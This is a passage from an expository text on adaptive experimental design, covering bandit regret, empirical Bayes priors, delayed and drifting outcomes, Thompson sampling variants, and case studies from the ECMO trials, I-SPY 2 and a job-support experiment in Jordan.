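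Precise estimates require more regret if success rates change during the experiment and the ministry wants to know the current effects. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, find the lowest achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors. An interval of width w needs about 1/w² recent observations of each treatment. If success rates can drift by up to L over the whole experiment, with a constant limit on their speed, those observations go out of date about L/w times. The extra regret per treatment is therefore of order 1/w² + L/w³, and when drift dominates, halving the width multiplies it by eight instead of four. The ministry incurs this regret even if the same programme is best throughout, because it must keep assigning people to programmes it knows are worse. Sahu and Wells also show that the ministry must generally assume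 a limit on the drift beforehand, since a low-regret experiment may not collect enough data to rule out faster changes.

### Learning the prior from other experiments

An organisation that runs many experiments can estimate its prior from their results, an approach called empirical Bayes. This addresses the main weakness of the Bayesian case for optional stopping. Correcting accurately for a lucky early result depends heavily on having the right prior. In the earlier example, trials that stopped early reported an average gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of 5. If gaps in similar trials average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the posterior mean for such a result is about 6.2 points, but it falls to 1.7 if the standard deviation is 2 points.

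Adusumilli and colleagues show that g-modelling, a common way of estimating the prior, remains valid under adaptive stopping, while another common method does not. G-modelling finds the prior that makes the reported estimates most likely, treating each as a normal estimate from a trial of fixed size. That assumption is wrong for trials that stopped early, but the stopping rule again only multiplies the likelihood by a factor that is the same for every prior. The fitted prior equals the average of the posteriors it produces. For a normal prior with mean zero and variance V, V is therefore chosen to equal the average, across experiments, of the squared posterior mean plus the posterior variance.

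The second method, f-modelling, calculates each posterior mean from the shape of the distribution of reported estimates. Stopping at significant results changes that shape, for instance by piling up estimates just past the threshold, so the corrections are wrong. Some newer methods also fail because they treat an experiment's sample size as separate evidence about its effect. The sample size depends on the results, so the analyst uses the same data twice.

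Adusumilli and colleagues applied g-modelling to 61 experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS, which did not disclose the rule it used to decide when to stop them. Typical effects were around a thousandth of a unit, and samples were in the hundreds of thousands. The estimated distribution appeared to have thick tails, meaning that a few changes had much larger effects than most, although 61 experiments are too few to be sure. The method requires experiments similar enough to share a prior, and it cannot correct for results the company leaves out.

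Analysts can also pool information within one experiment. Rosenman and Hunter (2026), in *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators*, pull the estimated effects of several treatments towards zero together, which adds some bias but can reduce the total squared error. They assume that assignment responds weakly enough to the results for the estimates to stay roughly normal. The reduction is guaranteed only under certain conditions. For the simplest of their estimators, with three treatment groups of equal size and equal variances, the guarantee requires a control group more than three times as large as each treatment group.

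## Delayed outcomes, changing conditions and small waves

Most of the rules so far assume that each wave's results arrive before the next wave starts and that success rates stay constant. But follow-up takes time and the job market changes. Both problems can cause a well-designed algorithm to select the wrong programme, and both are easier to prevent than to fix.

### Results that arrive late

If the ministry enrols 50 people a week and checks whether they are in work after six weeks, 300 people will have joined before the first result arrives. If it checks after a year, 2,600 will have joined. People who have enrolled but have no outcome yet are called the pipeline, and its size is the weekly recruitment multiplied by the weeks of follow-up. If the pipeline is as large as the planned sample, everyone will have been assigned a treatment before any results can guide the assignment. A trial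 of drug-releasing stents, which hold open a narrowed heart artery, recruited 1,058 patients in about seven months and followed them for a year, so recruitment ended before any one-year results came in.

Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, work out when to stop recruiting in this situation. Patients enter in pairs, one on the new treatment and one on the standard treatment, and the trial has three stages:

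1. The doctors recruit patients but have no results.
2. Results arrive while recruitment continues. After each one, the doctors update the posterior and decide whether to enrol another pair.
3. Recruitment stops for good. The doctors wait for the pipeline to empty, then choose a treatment using all the data.

Results from people already in the pipeline will arrive whether or not recruitment continues, and this changes the value of enrolling more people. In the earlier Bayesian example, with 100,000 people in the roll-out and 400 results in, another wave of 400 added 814 successes if the programmes were level. If 400 people are already in the pipeline, their results provide that gain, and a further wave adds only 183 successes. But if A leads by 4 points, the further wave adds 39 successes, about twice as many as the pipeline's results add.

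The prior mean determines whether to run a trial, and which kind. If it strongly favours one treatment, it is best to adopt that treatment without a trial. If it is close to the break-even point, a sequential trial is best. In between, it can be best to run a trial of fixed size that finishes recruiting before any results arrive.

Chick and colleagues applied the model to the stents, assuming that two million patients would benefit from the decision. With a prior mean near zero, the sequential design was worth about $20 million more than a trial of the original size and $10 million ($5 per patient) more than the best fixed-size trial. The pipeline results reversed the treatment choice in at most 3% of simulated trials. Slower recruitment left fewer patients in the pipeline, which increased the sequential design's advantage over the best fixed-size trial, but it also lowered the sequential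 design's expected value. A planner should therefore not slow recruitment just to make a trial more adaptive.

*Cost-effective clinical trial design* (Forster, Brealey and colleagues, 2021) applied the model retrospectively to ProFHER, a British trial that compared surgery with a sling for a broken upper arm. The trial enrolled 125 pairs of patients at about 47 pairs a year, and each pair cost about £4,080. With a one-year follow-up and a check after every ten pairs, the model would have stopped recruitment at 107 pairs. At that point, 60 pairs had results, and surgery appeared to be worth £1,110 less per patient than the sling, after putting a money value on health and subtracting treatment costs. Results from the 47 pairs still being followed up would have increased the difference to about £1,810. The recommendation would have been the same as in the real trial, and stopping early would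 have saved £73,000, or 5% of the budget.

When Forster and colleagues resampled the trial's data 5,000 times, with a maximum of 125 pairs, the design needed 73 pairs on average. The simulated trials ended with a recommendation for the sling 91% of the time, compared with 96% for a trial that always enrolled all 125 pairs. Over a third of the simulated trials stopped at the first check, with 57 pairs. The researchers doubted that such a small trial would persuade surgeons to change their practice.

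Delay can also bias the data if successes and failures arrive at different speeds. Suppose participants report a new job at once, but the ministry records a failure only after six weeks. Two programmes both have a 40% success rate, and half of those who find work do so within three weeks. Programme A has 100 people who have finished follow-up and 100 who enrolled three weeks ago, while B has 100 and 20. The ministry would have recorded 60 successes and 60 failures for A, a rate of 50%, and 44 successes and 60 failures for B, a rate of 42%. An adaptive rule would then send even more people to A. Treating everyone without a job as a failure creates the opposite bias, with rates of 30% for A and 37% for B. The ministry should leave each person out of the calculation until their six weeks are over.

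### Adapting to a quick substitute

A planner can shorten the delay by adapting to an earlier outcome. Kock and Thyrsgaard (2018), in *Optimal sequential treatment allocation*, describe a choice between imprecise information soon and more precise information later. More participants will compensate for noise in the early measure, but if that measure ranks the programmes differently from the outcome the ministry cares about, they will only make the ministry more confident in the wrong programme.

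Suppose advice gets 40% of people into work at six weeks and the grant 30%, but after a year the rates are 45% for advice and 50% for the grant. An algorithm that uses the six-week results will assign most people to advice. Even if the ministry waits for the one-year results before choosing, it may have too few people on the grant to compare the programmes reliably. With 60 of 1,000 participants on the grant, it would choose the wrong programme about 23% of the time, compared with 6% under an equal split.

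Before relying on a quick measure, the ministry should check whether earlier programmes that improved it also improved employment after one year. A correlation between the two across people isn't enough, because a programme could still affect only the quick measure. Without such evidence, the ministry can keep the split equal, use the quick measure to monitor for problems, and base the roll-out on employment after one year.

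### When success rates change during the experiment

Suppose programmes A and B are equally good. In the first wave, 100 people get each programme and half of each group find work. The ministry then assigns 160 people to A and 40 to B. Meanwhile, a large employer opens nearby, and the success rate rises to 70% for both programmes.

| | Programme A | Programme B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 |
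| Wave 2 | 112 of 160 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 0 |
| Pooled | 162 of 260 (62.3%) | 78 of 140 (55.7%) | 6.6 points |

The pooled gap appears because 62% of A's participants enrolled in the good period, compared with 29% of B's. In a real experiment, a chance lead of about six successes in the first wave would be enough for Thompson sampling to assign 80% of the second wave to A. The table leaves out that lead, so the whole gap comes from the change in the job market. Enrolling ten times as many people in each cell would not shrink the 6.6-point gap, but would put it four standard errors from zero.

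The false gap also affects later assignments. When conditions improve, the leading programme looks better than it is because more of its participants are recent, so it gets an even larger share. When conditions get worse, the leader looks worse than it is. If the success rates had fallen from 70% to 50%, A's pooled rate would have been 57.7% and B's 64.3%.

Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Best of Three Worlds*, report the same problem in marketing experiments at Amazon. In one, Thompson sampling was sending most customers message A by the second week, although message B had done better on most days. In another, Thompson sampling assigned half the customers, and a second method split the other half equally among the messages still in contention. The second method dropped one message as the worst after two weeks. Thompson sampling later gave that message to nearly all its customers,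 because it had moved customers to it just as results were improving for all the messages.

The simplest remedy is to compare programmes within each wave and then average the gaps. In the table, both gaps are zero, so any average is zero. If the true gap is constant across waves, the most precise average weights each wave by 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of people on the two programmes in that wave. The weights here are 50 for the first wave and 32 for the second. The second wave gets less weight because its 200 people, split 160 to 40, give as precise a comparison as 128 people split equally.

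Fiez and colleagues instead estimate how many successes each treatment would have had if everyone had received it, using the inverse-probability weights described earlier. For A, this gives 50/0.5 + 112/0.8 = 240 successes among 400 people. For B, it gives 50/0.5 + 28/0.2 = 240, so both rates are 60%. This method doesn't require a constant gap, but it becomes very imprecise when some assignment probabilities are small.

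Fiez and colleagues' own design avoids small assignment probabilities by splitting people equally each day among the remaining treatments. It drops a treatment only when an always-valid interval shows that another would have had more successes over the whole experiment so far. It could therefore drop a treatment that starts badly and would later become the best. They accept this risk because in their data the success rates moved a lot from day to day, while the gaps between treatments were fairly stable.

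Adding a programme midway makes the problem worse, because the new programme has no results from the earlier period. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling to Control for Time-Varying Effect* (2020) proposes a different parameterisation of Thompson sampling for such experiments. Whichever algorithm it uses, the ministry should compare people in the new programme only with people who enrolled in the others during the same period.

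### Thompson sampling that allows for conditions

Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, adapt Thompson sampling to changing conditions. They call the result deconfounded Thompson sampling. For the ministry, it would work as follows:

1. Record the conditions under which each person enrolled, such as the wave, the season or the region.
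2. Fit a model in which each result depends on the programme, on the conditions, and on how well that programme works in those conditions.
3. Draw one set of values from the posterior, and average each programme's drawn success rates over the conditions expected in the roll-out.
4. Give the next person the programme with the highest average.

In the two-wave example, the model would attribute the rise from 50% to 70% to conditions, so it would give A no advantage. Current conditions do not affect the odds directly, because the aim is to find one programme for everyone.

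Qin and Russo simulated a shop that tests several prices over a week, with 100 customers a day and demand that depends on the day. Ordinary Thompson sampling often failed to find a good price because it stopped testing some prices too early, even though the final choice used a correct analysis of its data. The deconfounded version chose about as well as an equal split and lost less during the week.

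An upper-confidence-bound rule did badly even with the correct model. On the first day, a price's average for the week is uncertain mainly because the other days haven't happened yet. Testing the price again on the same day hardly reduces that uncertainty, so its upper bound stays high and the rule keeps choosing it. By the end of the week, the shop has no first-day results for some prices and can't get them.

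Thompson sampling avoids this because it randomises. It assigns programme k with probability p(k), the posterior probability that k is best. The expected value of 1 divided by the best programme's assignment probability is therefore the sum of p(k) × 1/p(k), which equals the number of programmes. With three programmes it is 3, the same as under an equal split. Qin and Russo use this to prove that the best programme gets enough participants, on average over the prior, whatever order the conditions come in. The result also covers delayed outcomes if the planner waits for all of them before making the final choice.

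An algorithm cannot learn how well a programme works in winter until it has data from winter. If the ministry thinks the differences in effectiveness between programmes change with the seasons, it should run the experiment for a full year or accept the risk of extrapolating to seasons it did not observe. If those differences might shift permanently, for example because people start ignoring the reminders, an average over the whole experiment is a poor guide to the future.

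### How many waves are enough

Kasy and Sautmann ran their simulations with two, four and ten waves and the same total sample. Under exploration sampling, two waves achieved 64–79% of the reduction in policy regret that ten waves did, and four waves achieved 87–96%. For participants' own outcomes, the figures were 58–60% and 86–88%.

The first wave is always split equally, so assignment can adapt for 50% of participants with two equal waves, 75% with four and 90% with ten. This explains the figures for participants, because the shares for two and four waves are 56% and 83% of the share for ten, close to the simulated results.

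More waves also take longer if the ministry waits for each wave's results. With a six-week follow-up, four waves add 18 weeks of waiting and ten add 54, which gives conditions more time to change. Small waves also make comparisons within a wave harder. If each person has a 3% chance of being assigned reminders, there is a 54% chance that nobody in a wave of 20 gets them, and that wave can't be used to compare reminders with the other programmes. Fiez and colleagues add that when daily traffic is uneven, an update after one unusual day can affect the rest of a short experiment. For a ministry with slow outcomes, four waves of similar size are a sensible starting point.

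### Different programmes for different people

The best programme for a graduate may not be the best for someone who left school at 16. The ministry could run a separate adaptive experiment for each group, but each experiment would have less data. The next table shows how much worse separate experiments perform when the groups don't differ. In this example, advice works for 40% of people in every group and the grant for 30%, with 300 people on each programme in total.

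| Equal-sized groups | People per programme in each group | Chance of choosing the grant | Jobs lost per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 2 | 150 | 3.4% | 34 |
| 10 | 30 | 21% | 207 |

Now suppose there are two groups and the grant is 2 points better than advice for older people. Choosing correctly for them would add 100 jobs per 10,000 people, which is more than the number lost by splitting the data in two but less than the number lost by splitting it in ten. The ministry should therefore choose a few broad groups in advance, based on where it has reason to expect different effects.

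Kock and Thyrsgaard discuss a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye that leads to the opposite advice. If a planner makes no assumption about how effects vary with age, minimax regret requires ignoring data on 31-year-olds when choosing for 30-year-olds. With enough characteristics, nearly every person would be in a group with no data, so practical methods must assume that similar people respond similarly.

Kasy and Sautmann suggest a hierarchical model, in which each programme's success rates across groups come from a common distribution that the data help to estimate. Estimates for small groups then draw on data from the other groups, and exploration sampling sets separate shares for each group. Adjusting for characteristics adds much less regret than personalising treatment does. Qin and Russo's bound on regret hardly depends on how many characteristics the model includes, provided that participants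 are broadly representative of the population. Qin and Russo therefore recommend recording detailed characteristics even when everyone will eventually get the same programme.

### Interference and badly chosen priors

Interference occurs when one person's programme affects another person's outcome. Suppose 200 jobseekers compete for 70 vacancies, and advice doubles a person's chance of being hired relative to someone without it. If 100 people get advice, about 47% of them find work, compared with 23% of the others. If the ministry advises 160 people, the rates fall to 39% and 19%. If everyone gets advice, 35% find work, the same as if nobody had. The ministry would see a large benefit from advice, and could easily mistake the fall in success rates as more people are advised for a worsening job market. It can avoid this error by randomising whole towns instead of individuals and comparing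 their total employment, although it then has far fewer units to compare.

A badly chosen prior does the most damage when it is too confident. Suppose the ministry expects a new programme to help 30% of people and uses Beta(60, 140), which carries as much weight as 200 past participants. If 30 of the first 60 people find work, the posterior mean is only 35%, whereas the less confident Beta(6, 14) would give 45%. A result that was very unlikely under the prior is a warning sign, and here the probability of 30 or more successes was well under 1%. Before launch, the ministry should simulate results from the prior, ask people who know the programmes whether those results look plausible, and then repeat the design calculations with a wider prior. Qin and Russo suggest using past experiments to set the part of the prior that describes how much conditions change.

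### Simulating the design before launch

Nearly all these failures will show up in a simulation if the ministry includes their causes in it. The ministry should work through the following list before enrolling anyone.

- Choose several sets of true success rates, including one where all the programmes are equal, one where the best is slightly ahead and one where it is far ahead.
- Fix the practical settings. For a trial with delayed responses, *Optimal Bayesian predictive probability for delayed response in single-arm clinical trials* (2024) lists the smallest and largest sample, the number of people added between decisions, the speed of recruitment, the follow-up period and the timing of each decision.
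- Make outcomes arrive as late as they will in practice, with some missing, and check that the program uses only results that would be available on each date.
- Raise all the success rates by 20 points halfway through, then repeat with a fall. If the programmes are equal, the estimated gap should still average about zero.
- Use past records as well as a convenient distribution. In the ProFHER study, resampling the real data gave an average of 73 pairs, while drawing from a normal distribution gave 84.
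- Repeat the simulations with a prior that is too confident, one that is too wide and one that is centred on the wrong value.
- Run an equal split of the same size under the same conditions. If the adaptive design is barely better, use the equal split.
- Record the policy regret, the in-sample regret, the number of participants and the length of every simulated experiment. Look at the worst 5% of runs as well as the average, and count how often most participants got an inferior programme.
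- Run enough simulations to detect the differences that matter. With 1,000 runs, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 points. With 10,000 runs, it is 0.2 points.
- Test the actual assignment software with a small group of real people. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, tested their system for adaptive experiments both in simulations and with 200 participants.

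## What medical and policy trials have shown

The best-known adaptive trial in medicine, reported by doctors in Michigan in 1985, had only 12 patients. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood, on newborns whose lungs were failing. The doctors assigned babies by the randomised play-the-winner rule, which Robertson and colleagues describe as drawing balls from an urn. The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for standard care. After each outcome, the doctors added a ball for the treatment the baby had received if it lived, or for the other treatment if it died.

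The first baby was given extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) and lived, and the second was given standard care and died. The urn used to assign treatments then held three balls for ECMO and one for standard care, so the third baby had a 75% chance of ECMO. That chance rose with every survival. In the end, all 11 babies given ECMO lived, and the only baby given standard care died.

With flat priors, these results give a 98.9% probability that ECMO is better. Sokolova and colleagues found that the probability stayed high across the range of priors they examined. A sceptic who starts with a 50% prior on no difference reaches only 86%. Many doctors objected that the one baby on standard care might have been unusually sick. If one of the 12 babies had been certain to die on either treatment, and the doctors had picked one baby at random for standard care, the chance of the same result would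 have been 1 in 12.

A second American trial showed that records of earlier patients could not replace the missing comparison group either. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, the statistician James Ware chose an adaptive design on ethical grounds, although he accepted that a full comparison group would have given stronger evidence. The doctors split babies about equally between the two treatments until four had died on one, then gave everyone the other. Four of the ten babies on standard care died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 lived. The doctors had expected about 85% of such babies to die on standard care, based on past records, but only 40% did.

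British doctors settled the matter in 1996 with a trial that split 185 babies evenly between ECMO and standard care. On ECMO 30 of 93 died, compared with 54 of 92 on standard care. The Michigan doctors had therefore picked the right treatment, but Robertson and colleagues report that opponents of adaptive randomisation still cite the Michigan trial as a key reason to avoid it. The trial is a better argument against adapting from the first patient, because a short period of equal assignment would have prevented the 11-to-1 split.

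### Breast cancer drugs on a shared platform

A platform trial tests several treatments against one control group, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. Sharing the control group reduces the number of patients needed, even if the odds of assignment never change. Testing five drugs in separate trials, each with 60 people on the drug and 60 controls, takes 600 people, while a platform with one control group of 60 takes 360.

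I-SPY 2 is a platform trial of drugs that women with breast cancer take before surgery. Its main outcome is whether any invasive cancer remains in the tissue that surgeons remove, so results arrive within months instead of years. The researchers sort patients by tumour type and, as results come in, raise the odds of assigning each drug to patients with the types it seems to treat well. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* reports that a drug "graduates" when its estimated chance of success in a larger confirmatory trial passes 85%. Sokolova and colleagues count nine graduates among 23 treatments.

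One of the first treatments to graduate from I-SPY 2 combined a new drug, veliparib, with an older one, carboplatin. The researchers gave it to 72 women and compared them with 44 controls. In triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, they estimated that it cleared the cancer in 51% of patients, compared with 26% on standard treatment. In a larger trial that separated the two drugs, the cancer cleared in 53% of women on the combination, 58% on carboplatin without veliparib and 31% on neither, so the gain had come from carboplatin. I-SPY 2 had identified a good combination with very few patients, but it had no group on carboplatin alone, so no assignment algorithm could have shown which drug was responsible.

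It is also hard to say how much the changing odds contributed. Robertson and colleagues credit I-SPY 2 with showing that adaptive randomisation is feasible in cancer research, but note that such trials have other adaptive features. Dropping weak drugs early and sharing a control group would reduce the number of patients needed even under fixed odds.

Early stopping can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs, even if the odds of being assigned each treatment never change. The CALGB 49907 trial compared the drug capecitabine with standard chemotherapy in older women with breast cancer, and found that standard chemotherapy was better. Researchers had planned to enrol up to 1,800 patients but stopped at 633, once the predicted final result was clear enough.

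### Does adapting help with only two treatments?

Statisticians disagree most about trials that compare one new treatment with a control. Korn and Freidlin (2011), in *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, simulated adaptive assignment in such trials and found no benefit over an equal split. They recommended a fixed two-to-one ratio in favour of the new treatment if a better chance of receiving it would make patients more willing to join.

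Three statisticians wrote a reply the same year but missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters. It appeared 15 years later in *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), with a commentary by Sofía Villar. They objected that Korn and Freidlin had tested only one adaptive rule, a stabilised version of Thompson sampling by Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen. The statisticians compared this rule with one by Feifang Hu and Li-Xin Zhang, which steers the split of patients towards a target ratio that depends on the estimated success rates. To make the comparison fair, they gave each design as many patients as it needed for 80% power.

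The table shows their results for success rates of 20% on the control and 35% on the new treatment. The last column adds a calculation for a common group of 240 people, assuming everyone outside the trial gets the better treatment.

| Design | Patients needed | Failures in the trial | Failures among 240 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 219 | 159 | 172 |
| Fixed 2:1 | 240 | 168 | 168 |
| Thall and Wathen | 218 | 152 | 166 |
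| Hu and Zhang | 210 | 150 | 169 |

Among the same 240 people, Hu and Zhang's rule leads to only three fewer failures than an equal split, and Thall and Wathen's rule does better. Zhu and colleagues emphasise a difference of nine failures, but the trial using Hu and Zhang's rule also has nine fewer patients, some of whom would have had failures outside it. Fixed 2:1 assignment has four fewer failures than an equal split among the 240, although it looks worst if we count only failures in the trial. The designs differ by at most six failures, so Korn and Freidlin were right that the differences are small, but adapting does bring some benefit.

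In the simulations in *Worth Adapting?* (Lee, Chen and Yin), the better design also depends on whether one counts the patients without a response or compares response rates. An equal split usually needed fewer patients and left fewer of them without a response, while adaptive randomisation gave a higher response rate. Both results are possible because the adaptive trials were larger. Which matters more depends on what would happen to the extra patients outside the trial.

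The gain from adapting is limited. Thall and Wathen's rule gave the better treatment to 68% of patients instead of 50%. In a trial of 218 patients, with success rates 15 percentage points apart, that adds about six successes (218 × 0.18 × 0.15). *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that two groups of critics doubted the value of adapting, mainly when the new treatment is not much better than the old one, and that the statistician Donald Berry rejected their conclusion.

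The small average gain comes with more variation between trials. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the share of patients on the control had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points under Thall and Wathen's rule and about 4 under Hu and Zhang's. Thall and Wathen later became sceptical of outcome-adaptive randomisation. *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014) lists unpredictable group sizes, a risk of sending most patients to the worse treatment, and biased estimates among the method's drawbacks.

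Villar's commentary lists the assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's conclusion: trials never stop early, the control is never better than the new treatment, and outcomes are yes/no and arrive quickly. It also notes that they do not report how often their test gave false positives. Several of the assumptions favour fixed 2:1 assignment, which would give more patients the worse treatment if the control were better. Others, such as quick outcomes, favour the adaptive rule, which would have less data to adapt to if outcomes were slow.

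Villar also disputes the belief that an equal split always gives the most power. With success rates of 30% and 60%, Neyman allocation splits patients 48% to 52%, so an equal split is almost ideal. With rates of 70% and 90%, Neyman allocation gives 60% of patients the worse treatment because its outcomes vary more. Giving more people the better treatment then reduces power, so the trial needs more patients to make up for it. The case for adapting is stronger with three or more treatments, as described earlier.

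### What doctors owe the people in the trial

Supporters of adaptive randomisation defend it on ethical grounds as well as for its efficiency. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry argues that treating a trial participant well matters as much as treating someone who falls ill after the trial. The right design therefore depends on how common the disease is. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, so even a trial with thousands of participants includes only a tiny fraction of the patients who could benefit. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year, so a conventional trial could enrol most of the patients it was meant to help.

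Berry calculates that with two treatments, flat priors and 100 patients, the best adaptive plan successfully treats 64.9% of patients on average, compared with 50% if doctors ignore the results. Knowing the better treatment from the start would give 66.7%. But flat priors make large differences between treatments far too likely, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

Critics appeal to equipoise, the principle that doctors may randomise patients only while there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out that this argument depends largely on whose uncertainty counts. If doctors must be strictly indifferent between treatments, the first few results break equipoise, and shifting the odds towards the treatment that is doing better only partly solves the problem. Suppose treatment A has an 80% chance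 of being better. Under Thompson sampling, the next patient still has a 20% chance of getting B, whereas a patient who cared only about their own health would ask for A.

Many ethicists instead ask whether the wider community of experts is uncertain. An 80% probability that one treatment is better, based on a few dozen patients, would leave most experts undecided, so equipoise still holds. An equal split is then acceptable too, and doctors have no duty to change the odds of assignment. This counters the claim that fixed randomisation is unethical, but it doesn't show that adaptive randomisation is wrong.

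In 2015 Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman argued that two-treatment adaptive trials place a greater burden on patients for little gain and leave the conflict with equipoise unresolved. In *New oncology trial designs and equipoise* (2026), Kimmelman adds that equipoise should lead researchers to learn as much as possible from each patient. By that standard, an uneven split that makes the trial longer is a burden on patients. Berry would reply that the burden is justified if more of them get the better treatment. The disagreement is partly about how to weigh the interests of participants against those of later patients, which simulations cannot settle.

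Adaptive assignment also complicates consent. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (2019) warns that patients should not take favourable odds as a promise of personal benefit, since the trial exists to find out whether the treatments work. Patients who enrol late also get better odds, because earlier patients have already supplied data. Berry acknowledges this as a general principle that it is better to delay getting a disease. Recruiters should be ready for patients to ask whether they ought to wait.

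### Finding work in Jordan

The job-support experiment in Jordan, mentioned at the start, tested cash, advice and reminders against a control group. The International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian charity, ran it in three cities from February to November 2019, with 1,663 Syrians and 2,107 Jordanians. The cash grant was 65 Jordanian dinars (about $92). Everyone, including the control group, also received 4 dinars and a leaflet.

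Quinn and colleagues wanted to help participants but also to measure the effect of every programme. They combined Thompson sampling with an equal split, giving each option a probability of

0.8 × (posterior probability that it is best) + 0.05.

No option's share of new arrivals could therefore fall below 5%. If cash had a 70% chance of being best, 61% of new arrivals would get it. An option assigned to 5% of participants would have about 183 people, and its estimated employment rate would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, roughly twice as large as under an equal split.

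The researchers used a hierarchical model to calculate separate assignment probabilities for 16 groups, defined by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience. There were no outcomes for the first six weeks, so each option had a 25% chance of being assigned. After that, the algorithm at first assigned the reminders more often, then gradually less often after the twentieth week.

The adaptive algorithm had little to learn from, because six weeks after enrolment 4.9% of the control group had paid work and no programme changed this by as much as one percentage point. Quinn and colleagues estimate that adapting raised employment by 0.2 percentage points compared with an equal split, or seven or eight people in the whole experiment. One of the researchers says in Caria (2021) that there were almost no gains from adapting. Assignment probabilities did shift in a few groups. By the last week,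 nearly 60% of Syrian women with little schooling and no work experience were getting cash.

Later surveys told a different story for the Syrians, though not for the Jordanians.

| Effect on Syrians' employment, in points | Cash | Advice | Reminders | Control group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | +1.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 | 2.7% |
| Two months | +5.2 | +4.7 | +3.5 | 9.1% |
| Four months | +3.8 | +1.9 | +0.3 | 5.2% |

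At four months, cash also raised Syrians' average earnings by about 65%. These results are promising but not conclusive. After adjusting for the number of programmes tested, the researchers estimated the false discovery rate for cash's effect on employment at 5.1% at two months and 8.1% at four. They had to cancel a six-month survey because of the pandemic.

The change is large for two weeks, and Quinn and colleagues suspect that it reflects how the interviews were done. A stranger made the six-week calls, while the caseworkers who had enrolled the participants ran the later surveys. Refugees may have been more willing to tell a familiar caseworker about informal jobs. Familiarity could also have encouraged people to report good news to someone who had given them money, although the Jordanians, who were interviewed the same way, reported no gains.

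The algorithm optimised a measure that missed most of the apparent benefit. When the researchers simulated the experiment with two-month employment as the target, the expected employment rate was 11.2% with no programme, 12.4% with an equal split and 13.4% with adaptive assignment. Adapting therefore nearly doubled the gain, but this is probably too optimistic because the simulation, like Kasy and Sautmann's, treats the estimated effects as the true ones. By comparison, the Indian farm-advice experiment recorded its target, a completed call, within two days.

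Forecasts by the charity's staff show how risky it would have been to start from a confident prior. Before the results came in, local staff's median forecast of six-week employment in the cash group was 20%, while senior staff in New York forecast 7%. Both sets of staff correctly expected cash to do best, so their ranking of the treatments was more useful than their numerical forecasts.

### Is there one best programme for each group?

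Quinn and colleagues also estimated that giving each of the 16 groups its best programme would raise employment six weeks after enrolment by 1.7 points over offering nothing, compared with 0.6 points for giving everyone the best single programme. The difference suggests a benefit from targeting, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish one.

*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) questions the first figure. The original model gives zero probability to a tie, so it assumes that every group has exactly one best option. If no programme works for some group, all four options are tied for best, and which one has the highest estimate and gets picked is mostly luck.

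The bias can be large. With an equal split, each option would have had about 57 people in each group. At an employment rate of 5%, each estimated rate would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The highest of four such estimates would be about 3 points above the true rate on average, even if no programme had any effect. The hierarchical model removes much of this error by pulling the estimates together, but it removes the right amount only if its assumptions are correct.

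Each day, Whitehouse and colleagues' method uses data from earlier participants to select the best option for each group, then tests that choice on the people who enrol that day, using inverse-probability weights. This prevents a lucky result that influenced a choice from also counting as evidence that the choice was good. The table shows the estimated gain over offering nothing, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

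| | Original Bayesian method | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, six weeks | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) |
| Everyone, two months | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) |
| Everyone, four months | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) |
| Syrians, two months | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) |

For the whole sample, the new intervals all include zero, but this does not prove that the original figures were wrong. The new method tends to give low estimates in small samples, because the choices it tests early on rest on little data. Its intervals are also wide enough to include the original estimate in two of the three cases.

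The result for Syrians at two months is more convincing. Whitehouse and colleagues take it as support for personalising treatment, but that support is weaker than it seems because the 7.1-point gain in employment is relative to offering nothing. Giving cash to every Syrian raised employment by 5.2 points at two months, so most of the gain could come from cash. It is also the only one of their nine estimates, across three samples and three dates, whose interval excludes zero. On this evidence, a charity could reasonably offer cash to all Syrian jobseekers, but it has little basis for choosing among 16 groups.

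### What regulators ask for

Drug companies have less freedom than a charity because they need a regulator's approval. Quinn and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally recommended simple, non-adaptive designs, except that trials could stop early. Its guidance on adaptive trials, finalised in 2019, accepts changes to the odds of assignment under certain conditions. The company should set out every planned adaptation before the trial, limit the chance of a false positive, estimate the effect reliably, and keep interim comparisons from the people who run the trial. For complex designs, it should use simulations to show how often the trial would reach a wrong conclusion. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the agency that its approach is sound.

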